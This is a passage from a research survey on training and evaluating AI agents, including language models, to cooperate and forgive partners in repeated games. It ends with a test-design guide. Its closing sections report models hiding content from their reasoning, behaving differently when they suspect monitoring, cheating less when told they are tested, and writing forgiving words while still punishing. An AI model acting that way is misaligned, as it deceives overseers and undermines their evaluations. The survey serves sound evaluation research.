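The way the language models in these tests treated a failing partner was a side effect of training for other purposes. Researchers have also trained agents directly on repeated games to see whether they can learn to cooperate without being exploited.

### Why self-interested learners end up defecting

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to higher rewards. Suppose A and B both learn this way from the usual payoffs, and both start by choosing at random. B's next move doesn't depend on what A did, so defecting earns A 2 points more than cooperating if B cooperates and 1 point more if B defects, an average of 1.5 a round. The same is true for B, so both learn to defect. Once both mostly defect, an agent that tries cooperating loses a point and gets nothing in return. If one agent played tit-for-tat, the other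 would earn more by cooperating, but neither has a reason to learn tit-for-tat while the other chooses at random.

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) calls agents naive learners if they treat their partner as a fixed part of the environment. In the paper's iterated prisoner's dilemma, each agent loses 1 point a round under mutual cooperation and 2 under mutual defection. Naive learners lost an average of 1.98 points a round, so they defected almost all the time.

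The same kind of training also makes language models defect, even though they don't start from random choices. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on the prisoner's dilemma by having them play copies of themselves. All the models initially scored higher than they would have under mutual defection, but their scores then fell to that level.

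The general training that turns a raw model into an assistant may also affect forgiveness. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three training stages of seven open-weight model families in six games. Showing the models 40 past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the raw models, 8 points after fine-tuning on example answers, and 11 points after further optimization. But the raw models are a poor baseline for forgiveness. In a three-player donation game with 40 rounds visible, they cooperated 53 to 54 percent of the time whatever the payoffs, which is close to chance.

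### LOLA and the partner's next learning step

Foerster and colleagues' remedy, called LOLA, has each agent consider how its own behavior will change what its partner learns. Let θ_A and θ_B be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and let V_A and V_B be their expected returns. A naive learner adjusts θ_A to increase V_A(θ_A, θ_B). A LOLA agent instead increases

V_A(θ_A, θ_B + Δθ_B),

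where Δθ_B is the change B would make in one naive learning step. This adds a term to A's update, proportional to

(∂V_A/∂θ_B) × (∂²V_B/∂θ_A∂θ_B).

The first factor measures how A's return changes when B's policy changes. The second measures how A's policy changes the direction in which B learns. If A cooperates only with a partner that has cooperated, B earns more by cooperating and will learn to do so. The extra term therefore favors conditional cooperation.

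"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" (LOLA) tested agents on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent loses 1 point a round if both cooperate and 2 points if both defect. Two LOLA agents lost an average of 1.06 points a round, and the paper reports an 81 percent probability that they played tit-for-tat. For naive learners, it reports a probability of 20.8 percent and an average loss of 1.98 points. The 20.8 percent can't mean that a fifth of their training runs ended in cooperation, because their average loss would then have been about 1.79 points, even if all the other runs ended in mutual defection.

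Learning tit-for-tat solves only part of B's problem, because when both agents play it, one crash starts a cycle of retaliation. Foerster and colleagues added no errors to the game, so their agents had little reason to learn a more forgiving rule.

LOLA also needs to know the partner's policy. The researchers tested this in the Coin Game, where two agents collect red and blue coins on a grid. An agent gets 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's color, the other agent loses 2 points. When LOLA agents knew each other's policies, about 80 percent of the coins they took were their own color. When they had to estimate those policies from past moves, only about 60 percent were.

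Another weakness is that LOLA assumes its partner is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behavior as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return, and proposes a more consistent version. *LOQA* (2024) reviews other variants, including one that mixes LOLA with a more stable learning rule.

### Learned tit-for-tat

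In a game like Coins, no single move is labeled "defect", so an agent can't simply copy its partner's last action. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, built a version of tit-for-tat for such games. They first train two policies, one that maximizes both players' total points and one that maximizes only the agent's own. During play, the agent switches between them:

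1. It starts with the cooperative policy.
2. After each partner move, it simulates how much the partner gained compared with the cooperative move, and adds this to a running debit.
3. When the debit passes a threshold, it plays the selfish policy for *k* rounds, with *k* long enough that the partner loses more than it gained.
4. It then clears the debit and returns to the cooperative policy, whatever the partner did during the punishment.

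The threshold makes the agent lenient, and the last step makes it forgiving. Raising the threshold makes the agent more tolerant of errors, but it also lets a partner defect more without being punished.

However, the rule has no contrition. Suppose two copies play the ordinary prisoner's dilemma with a threshold of zero. A defection gains 2 points and a round of mutual defection loses 2, so the punishment must last two rounds to outweigh the gain. After A's crash on day two, B punishes on days three and four. A sees B's defection on day three as unprovoked and punishes on days four and five, but B has gone back to cooperating by day five. Play runs CC, DC, CD, DD, DC, CD, DD, DC and so on, and each agent averages 2 points, less than in tit-for-tat's vendetta. A threshold above 2 would excuse one crash, but the debit doesn't fade while the partner behaves well, so a second crash months later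 could still start the cycle.

Lerer and Peysakhovich didn't deliberately introduce accidents of this kind, but their agents had to cope with errors in their own estimates. In Coins, two copies of their agent scored 63 points each, compared with 68 for two unconditional cooperators and 2 for two selfish agents. A grim version, which switched to the selfish policy for good after any unexpected move, also scored 2 because it treated harmless differences in how its partner cooperated as defections. An agent that judges its partner by the harm done, rather than by whether the partner made the expected moves, avoids many unintended conflicts.

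The rule also led other agents to cooperate. A new selfish agent learned to leave its partner's coins alone when trained with a partner that followed the rule, but learned to take them when trained with one that always cooperated.

### Learning without seeing the partner's rewards

The cooperative policy in that method requires the partner's rewards during training, which a competing company's agent would be unlikely to share. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, have the agent estimate them by imagining itself in its partner's place. The agent learns a function Q(own action, partner's action), which estimates its own future reward. It also learns to predict the partner's response, *b̂*, to each action *a* it might take. Its cooperative policy then favors actions with a high value of

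Q(*a*, *b*) + α × Q(*b̂*, *a*),

where *b* is the partner's action and α sets how much the partner's reward counts. Suppose α is 1, only the current round matters, and B always cooperates. With the usual payoffs, cooperating is worth 3 + 3 = 6 to A and defecting is worth 5 + 0 = 5, so A cooperates even though it could exploit B. Subtracting the second term instead of adding it gives a policy that tries to hurt the partner. The method assumes that both agents have the same available actions and broadly similar incentives.

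The agent switches between the two policies much as Lerer and Peysakhovich's does. It keeps a running total of how far its results fall short of what a cooperative partner would have given it. When the total gets too high, the agent punishes for a fixed number of rounds and then resets the total to zero.

Without this switch, PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, easily exploited the agent. In a prisoner's dilemma that gave each player 3 points for mutual cooperation and 4 for exploiting a cooperator, the agent averaged 0.7 points and PPO 3.7. With the switch, the two together scored 5.99 of a possible 6 points, whereas two PPO agents together scored 2. The switch worked even when both agents were still learning. Repeatedly punishing a defector and then offering it another chance can therefore teach it to cooperate.

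The experiment doesn't show what happens after an accident, though, because Morri and colleagues added no errors and, when they paired copies of their agent, used the version that always cooperates. Two copies with the switch could face the same problem as two copies of Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent, since neither agent recognizes a justified punishment.

### Training against varied partners

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got agents to cooperate by changing their partners, without a special learning rule. The agents played half of their 100-round games against another learner and half against randomly chosen memory-one strategies. Each agent had to infer which kind of partner it had from that partner's moves.

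Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other, but they learned to defect if they trained only against another learner or were told at the start who their partner was.

The researchers explain this result through extortion, in which an agent cooperates just often enough to make cooperation its partner's best choice, while keeping a larger share of the points. To test this, they first trained an agent on random partners, and it learned to find the best response to each one during a game. A new agent trained against it then learned to extort it. When two extorting agents trained against each other, each pushed the other toward cooperation.

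A mixed pool also gives agents practice with isolated defections, since random strategies produce many of them. But a random partner differs from a cooperative one that defected by accident, and an agent may gain nothing by resuming cooperation with a random partner. Weis and colleagues measured how much their agents cooperated but did not measure how they recovered from a mistake.

### Advantage Alignment in language models

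LOLA is impractical for large language models because its computing cost grows with the square of the number of parameters. Piche and colleagues instead adapted a cheaper method called Advantage Alignment, which changes only how much credit an agent gets for each action. An agent's advantage in round *t*, written A_t, is how much more it earned from that round onward than it did in parallel plays of the same game. Ordinary training reinforces an action in proportion to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment uses

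A_t(own) + βγ × A_t(partner) × Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) A_k(own).

- The first term is the ordinary credit for the agent's own reward.
- A_t(partner) is positive if the partner did better than average from this round onward.
- The sum adds up the agent's own past advantages, with recent rounds counting more. It is positive if things have gone well for the agent and negative if they have gone badly.
- γ sets how quickly old rounds fade, and β sets the strength of the whole addition.

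In the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers used β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. Suppose B's advantage was −2 last round and zero before that. The discounted sum is −1.8, so an action that now gives A an advantage of 1 loses 0.81 of credit, and B learns to withhold help. If B's advantage had been +2, the same action would have gained 0.81. The formula is needed only in training, when the partner's advantages are available, and the trained model plays using what it can observe.

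The formula does not account for why B did badly. A loss caused by A's crash encourages retaliation as much as one caused by deliberate cheating, and either loss still has 39 percent of its original weight nine rounds later.

The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B on ten-round versions of three games. The first was the prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs and the actions renamed A and B. In the second, two agents bid for items that one may value more than the other, and both do best over time if each item goes to the agent that values it more. The third was a similar game played for coins, but each agent's valuation depended on a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the agents exchanged messages before bidding. After ordinary training, agents in the third game told the truth about their hands but still claimed every coin.

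In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with Advantage Alignment averaged 2.96 points when playing copies of themselves, compared with 1.0 when the researchers removed the term the method adds. The table shows average points per round in the bidding games, with the first-named agent's score first.

| Pairing | Bidding, no messages | Bidding with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment with a copy | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
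| Defector with a copy | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Advantage Alignment with a cooperator | 134.0 / 102.7 | 44.9 / 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment with a defector | 82.0 / 86.5 | 26.2 / 30.0 |
| Cooperator with a defector | 68.3 / 141.7 | 17.5 / 50.6 |

The trained agents lost little to defectors, but they took some advantage of partners that always cooperated. An opponent trained specifically to beat them learned to cooperate instead. A similar opponent learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, sometimes by insisting that scissors beat rock.

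Piche and colleagues didn't test accidental defections. Punishing a defector doesn't by itself show forgiveness, since grim trigger also punishes. The best evidence of forgiveness comes from a few example games in which the trained agent punished a defection and resumed cooperating after its partner did. Tit-for-tat does the same, but it may not be enough to restore cooperation when both agents follow it. If two copies played exact tit-for-tat, a single accidental defection in round two would reduce their average over ten rounds from 3 points to 2.55. The score of 2.96 doesn't show that the trained agents would avoid this loss, because nothing in those games forced an accidental defection.

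The method was also unreliable. Two of the eight training runs usually ended in greedy play, and all three attempts to train a different model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down into malformed output.

### Fine-tuning on forward-looking reasoning

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu and colleagues trained a model on examples of reasoning instead of with rewards. They collected the reasoning that six models had written while playing the public goods game. Another language model scored a sample of 12,000 of these texts on how forward-looking, coherent and specific about past rounds they were. After further filtering, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,751 examples.

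The table shows how often the model cooperated before and after this training, with 80 past rounds visible.

| Game | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3% | 100% | 14.7 |
| Public goods game | 50.3% | 99.9% | 49.6 |
| Trust game | 34.8% | 100% | 65.2 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% | 79.3 |

The training examples came only from the public goods game, so the model hadn't memorized which option to pick in the other three games. But it may have learned to cooperate unconditionally. The researchers selected examples for the reasoning in them, not the action chosen, yet 98 percent ended in cooperation. Only about 35 examples ended in defection, so a model that always cooperated would match nearly all of the training data.

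The results can't settle the question, because they come from games between copies of the fine-tuned model. When both copies cooperate every time, there is no defection to forgive. Liu and colleagues report no games between the fine-tuned model and a defector. Such games would have shown whether the model could still protect itself.

In the traveler's dilemma, one or two of the eight runs at some shorter history lengths collapsed into a race to name the lowest number. This hints that the model's cooperation wasn't wholly unconditional, and suggests that the model couldn't always restore cooperation once it had broken down. A better training set would include forward-looking reasoning that leads to punishing a persistent defector, as well as reasoning that leads to cooperating again with a reformed one.

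### Forgiving words and unforgiving choices

Researchers can also change a model's behavior without retraining it. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) looked for a direction in Qwen 2.5-7B's internal activations that corresponds to forgiveness. They instructed the model to be forgiving or unforgiving while it answered questions, then took the average difference between its activations in the two cases. Adding a multiple of this difference to its activations as it writes should make the model more forgiving.

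The researchers tried this on eight short scenarios, most of which described a partner's past misconduct. As they strengthened the effect, GPT-4.1 mini rated the model's answers as more forgiving in every game, but the model's choices became less forgiving in the trust game, in a game where it could pay to punish a partner, and in a game where it chose between partners. In the trust game, the altered model wrote about rebuilding confidence but sent its partner only about $30 of a possible $100.

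Some of these choices may be sensible. Sending a small amount to a partner that kept everything last time can reasonably offer it a second chance. In the partner-choice scenario, one candidate had treated others fairly in eight of ten games and the other in two, so preferring the first needn't reflect a grudge. It is harder, however, to describe paying $5 to make a partner lose $15 as forgiveness.

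The study covers one small model making one-off decisions, so it doesn't show how the altered model would behave over a long relationship. But the results show a risk in training agents with another model as the judge. If the judge rewards forgiving language, the agent can learn to write kindly about a partner while continuing to punish it.

### Errors, exploiters and long games

None of these experiments deliberately reversed agents' moves during training. In a game without accidents, a defection usually means the partner's policy is to defect, so an agent gains little by learning to forgive it. Training therefore has to include honest partners whose actions sometimes fail. If the agents will keep separate logs, training should also include misread moves, because an agent that learns only from execution errors may rely on contrition, which fails when the logs differ.

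When errors are rare, short games give an agent little practice in responding to accidental defections. If 1 percent of moves go wrong, only 18 percent of ten-round games contain an accident, compared with 98 percent of 200-round games. Raising the error rate would provide more practice but could teach the agent to excuse too many defections as accidents. A designer could vary the rate between games and either tell the agent what it is or let the agent estimate it.

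The training partners need to include exploiters, because an agent that encounters only accidental defections would do best by always cooperating. If the only exploiters are ones that always defect, the agent could still learn tit-for-two-tats, which a partner can exploit by defecting every second day. Training new exploiters against the current agent would find such patterns without the designer having to anticipate them. Piche and colleagues trained exploiters this way, but only after they had finished training their agent. The share of exploiters also matters, because the agent will learn to treat a first defection as if real partners were dishonest as often as its training partners were.

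Finally, future rewards have to count enough for retaliation to deter cheating and for a restored partnership to be worth having. In reinforcement learning, the discount factor plays the same role as the chance of another round, so lowering it reduces how generous an agent can safely be. The games must also be long enough, since an agent that suffers an accidental defection in the ninth round of ten has only one round left to learn that forgiving was worthwhile.

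## How to test whether an agent forgives well

An agent's cooperation rate alone doesn't show whether it forgives well. An agent that always cooperates scores 100 percent, although any partner can exploit it. Grim trigger, which never forgives a defection, also scores 100 percent in games where no one defects. If half the partners in a test are cooperators and half are defectors, a cooperation rate of 50 percent could come from an agent that cooperates only with the cooperators, one that cooperates only with the defectors, or one that tosses a coin.

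### Four measures

These measures all start from a partner's first defection, in round *t*.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Return rate | *r* = trials in which the agent cooperates in round *t* + 1, divided by all trials |
| Rounds to recovery | *k* = the smallest number for which both agents cooperate in rounds *t* + *k* and *t* + *k* + 1 |
| Loss to a repeat offender | *L* = R − *v*, where *v* is the agent's average points per round against a partner that keeps defecting |
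| Accident or intent | *d* = *r* after an accidental defection, minus *r* after a deliberate one |

Some matches never recover, so a tester should report the share that recover within, say, ten rounds as well as an average. The last measure, *d*, requires evidence that separates accidents from deliberate defections. If both look the same in the agent's log, *d* should be zero.

The next table gives the first three measures for some fixed rules, with the usual payoffs and no further errors. The recovery measure uses a partner that plays contrite tit-for-tat.

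| Rule | Return rate | Rounds to recovery | Loss, partner defects every second round | Loss, partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100% | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 100% | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, *q* = 1/3 | 33% | 1.7 on average | 0.83 | 2.33 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0% | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0% | Never | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| Grim trigger | 0% | Never | 0 | 2 |

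A test needs more than one kind of offender, because only the constant defector reveals the difference between tit-for-two-tats and unconditional cooperation. It also needs more than one kind of cooperative partner. Tit-for-tat returns to cooperation here because its partner is contrite, but two copies of it would retaliate against each other forever. Win-stay, lose-shift returns to cooperation with a copy of itself in two rounds, but it never settles into cooperation with the contrite partner, because it earns 5 points when it punishes, so it keeps defecting.

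### Imposed histories and real play

A tester can describe a past defection in the prompt, as Pal and colleagues did, or let the agents play. Describing the defection puts the agent in the same position in every trial, which isolates its response. But the agent never made the moves that the prompt attributes to it, and the trial ends after one answer. The tester then has to calculate recovery from separate answers, assuming that the agent behaves the same way late in a conflict as at the start.

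Real play shows directly whether cooperation recovers, but the agents decide whether and when a defection happens. A model that provokes its partners will face more retaliation than a peaceful one, so the two models' rates of returning to cooperation are measured in different situations. A tester can get most of the benefits of both real play and a controlled defection by letting the agents play and having the software change one cooperative move to a defection in a chosen round.

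### What CoopEval measures

*CoopEval* tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in four games. It rescales payoffs to 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates. The models averaged 0.07 in single-round games and 0.59 when they played repeatedly with the same partner.

Reputation helped less. The average was 0.32 when partners changed every round and each model saw its new partner's recent record. It was 0.23 when the models also saw the records of the partner's earlier partners. The models apparently didn't benefit from this fuller record, though it could help a model recognize a justified punishment. Most of the gap between the two scores comes from the trust game.

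In the reputation games, models defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against a partner that had defected in its previous round. They also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. Agents lack a history only in the first round, so this difference may just reflect a general decline in cooperation afterwards. It may not mean that an offender that reforms would still be treated worse than a newcomer.

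These figures are weak evidence about recovery. *CoopEval* groups its cooperation rates by the partner's last move alone, so the rate after a partner's defection combines rounds where the model had cooperated (CD) with rounds where both had defected (DD). An agent that keeps cooperating after a first defection but never resumes cooperation after mutual defection could get the same rate as one that does the opposite. The matches also lasted only five rounds on average, with three repeats per pairing, and the paper doesn't report how many rounds recovery took.

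The recorded matches might still contain useful evidence. Each model output a probability of cooperating, and the software used it to choose the move at random. An agent that chose 90 percent would therefore sometimes defect by chance, and a researcher could check how its partner responded over the following rounds.

### What SODE measures

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, measure the response to a betrayal more directly. They calculate

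drop = P(cooperate after CC) − P(cooperate after CD),

with the model's own move first. Five small open-weight models played 30-round games against two extortionate partners and two generous ones. The last column shows how much more the models cooperated with the generous partners.

| Model | Type | Drop after betrayal | Generous minus extortionate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | +0.93 | +0.53 |
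| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | +0.47 | +0.33 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | +0.09 | +0.02 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Instruction-tuned | +0.14 | +0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction-tuned | −0.28 | −0.12 |

The average drop was 0.49 for the reasoning models and −0.07, a slight rise, for the instruction-tuned ones. Jung and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models comply passively and are easy to exploit. That fits Llama, which cooperated more after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation, but Gemma's drop was larger than Olmo's, so the two types overlap.

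A large drop also doesn't reliably show that an agent forgives well. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both score 1, the maximum, while generous tit-for-tat scores 2/3. To tell tit-for-tat from grim trigger, a tester has to follow the match until the partner cooperates again.

The scripted partners also limit the results, because no model in this part of the study faced a partner that cooperated for a while and then defected first. The extortionate partners always defect in the first round. The generous ones start by cooperating and never defect after mutual cooperation, so only the model can defect first in those matches.

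Jung and colleagues put five copies of a model in each group and recorded the round in which each agent first defected. In some groups, two of the five were instructed to treat occasional defections as mistakes and to punish only briefly. These two agents delayed the others' first defection by about 0.6 rounds in groups of reasoning models, but brought it forward by 1.4 rounds in groups of instruction-tuned models. A test of forgiveness has to measure what agents do after the first defection, which this measure does not cover.

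To test the effect of reputation, the researchers showed models a stranger's recent moves and a score from −5 to 5, which adds a point for each cooperative move and subtracts one for each defection. Reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, and instruction-tuned models 37 points more often. A stranger that defected once and then cooperated four times has the same score as one that cooperated four times and then defected. Comparing how models treat these two strangers would show whether they give credit for reform, but the paper reports cooperation only by score.

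### A worked test design

Suppose the model under test plays B and a script plays A. A's first defection comes in round 1, 5 or 20, and A either gives no explanation or sends a message saying that its job crashed. Afterwards A either plays contritely or defects every second round, repeating the excuse each time if it gave one. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 conditions.

Each match should run for the same number of rounds after the defection, say 20, so that B has equal time to recover in every condition. The prompt should give the probability of another round instead of the exact number of rounds. The tester also needs matches without defection, because a return rate of 60 percent means little if B cooperates 60 percent of the time anyway. If B defects before A does, the tester should report that match separately, since A's defection may then look like retaliation.

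The three timings test whether B uses A's record. In the earlier example with two types of partner, the chance that A is an opportunist is 53 percent after a defection in round 1, 8 percent after one in round 5 and almost zero after one in round 20. B should therefore be more willing to forgive a defection that happens in a later round.

B cannot know which kind of partner it faces when it first responds, so the tester can combine the two kinds to calculate the return rate. The later rounds show whether B restores cooperation with the contrite partner and stops believing the exploiter's excuses.

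Both partners send the same excuse, so the tester can't use the message to measure *d*. Measuring *d* requires two more conditions in which B sees a trusted log of the move A chose. In one, A chose to cooperate but its tool failed, and in the other, A chose to defect.

### How many trials

To compare two return rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the 5 percent significance level with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the number of trials needed in each condition is

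*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p̄* is the average of the two rates. For 50 and 70 percent, the numerator is about 3.72 and the denominator is 0.04, which gives 93 trials per condition. All 12 conditions would take 1,116 matches. Testing whether the excuse works 20 points better in round 20 than in round 1 takes roughly twice as many matches per condition, because it compares two differences.

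Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. If an agent cooperates in 14 of 30 trials, the 95 percent confidence interval for its return rate runs from about 30 to 64 percent. With the usual payoffs, the safe limit for an agent that forgives at a fixed rate is 33 percent, so 30 trials aren't enough to tell whether this agent is within the limit or at almost twice the limit.

The formula also requires the trials to be independent. A model may give nearly the same answer every time it gets the same prompt, in which case 93 trials of one prompt show little about how it would respond to a slightly different one. The tester should spread the trials over several wordings, payoffs and cover stories.

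### Wording and familiar games

Jung and colleagues added a sentence to Qwen's prompt, but not to the other models', reminding it that the best move for one round may not produce the highest total. The gap between Qwen's cooperation with generous and extortionate partners rose from 0.53 to 0.80. The drop in its cooperation after a betrayal hardly changed, from 0.93 to 0.91. The paper's summary table obscures this by comparing the 0.91 with 0.49, the average for all three reasoning models, instead of with Qwen's own 0.93.

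The same study named the actions C and D and used the standard payoffs, which a model could easily recognize. *CoopEval* used neutral labels, but its researchers still suspect that the prisoner's dilemma is overrepresented in training data. They say the models performed best in that game, although with repetition the models scored higher in the trust game (0.89) than in the prisoner's dilemma (0.77). They scored much lower in the traveler's dilemma (0.36) and the public goods game (0.33). A good result in one game is therefore weak evidence about another, and a test should include an ordinary task, such as exchanging files, in which a delivery fails.

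### Words and actions

The tester should score the agent's actions rather than its words, since Sun and Zhang found that a model can write forgivingly while it keeps punishing. In *SODE*, Llama's explanations used 0.08 cooperative words per 100 in ordinary groups and 2.26 in groups that included the two forgiving agents. Yet the ordinary agents in the mixed groups cooperated about 11 percentage points less than those in the ordinary groups. The forgiving agents may have written many of those cooperative words, which is another reason not to measure behavior by word counts.

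Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. The tests don't show how often models do this without instructions.

### Models that suspect a test

A sudden defection in a tidy game with a points table looks like a test, and current models often detect this. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. One of its findings, according to 凤凰网, is that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored.

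A model's awareness that it is being tested matters here only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

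A tester can measure the effect by running the same matches with and without a line about testing. peralice (2026) did this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a task that offered a tempting way to cheat. A line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. The author calls the results tentative.

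Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that telling agents the correct objective of an evaluation raised their success rate substantially, while telling them an incorrect one lowered it. Telling them only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. A model that infers that a test rewards kindness might forgive everything, while one that infers that it rewards points might exploit a forgiving partner. The tester could therefore add two versions of the prompt, one naming forgiveness as the objective and one naming points. If the return rate differs widely between them, the result without a stated objective probably depends on which objective the model infers.

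Hsu and Arnesen also compared their models' decisions in evaluations with similar decisions in real use, and all six models did worse in the evaluations. An operator with enough records could make the same comparison for forgiveness by checking how its deployed agent treated partners whose jobs really had crashed.
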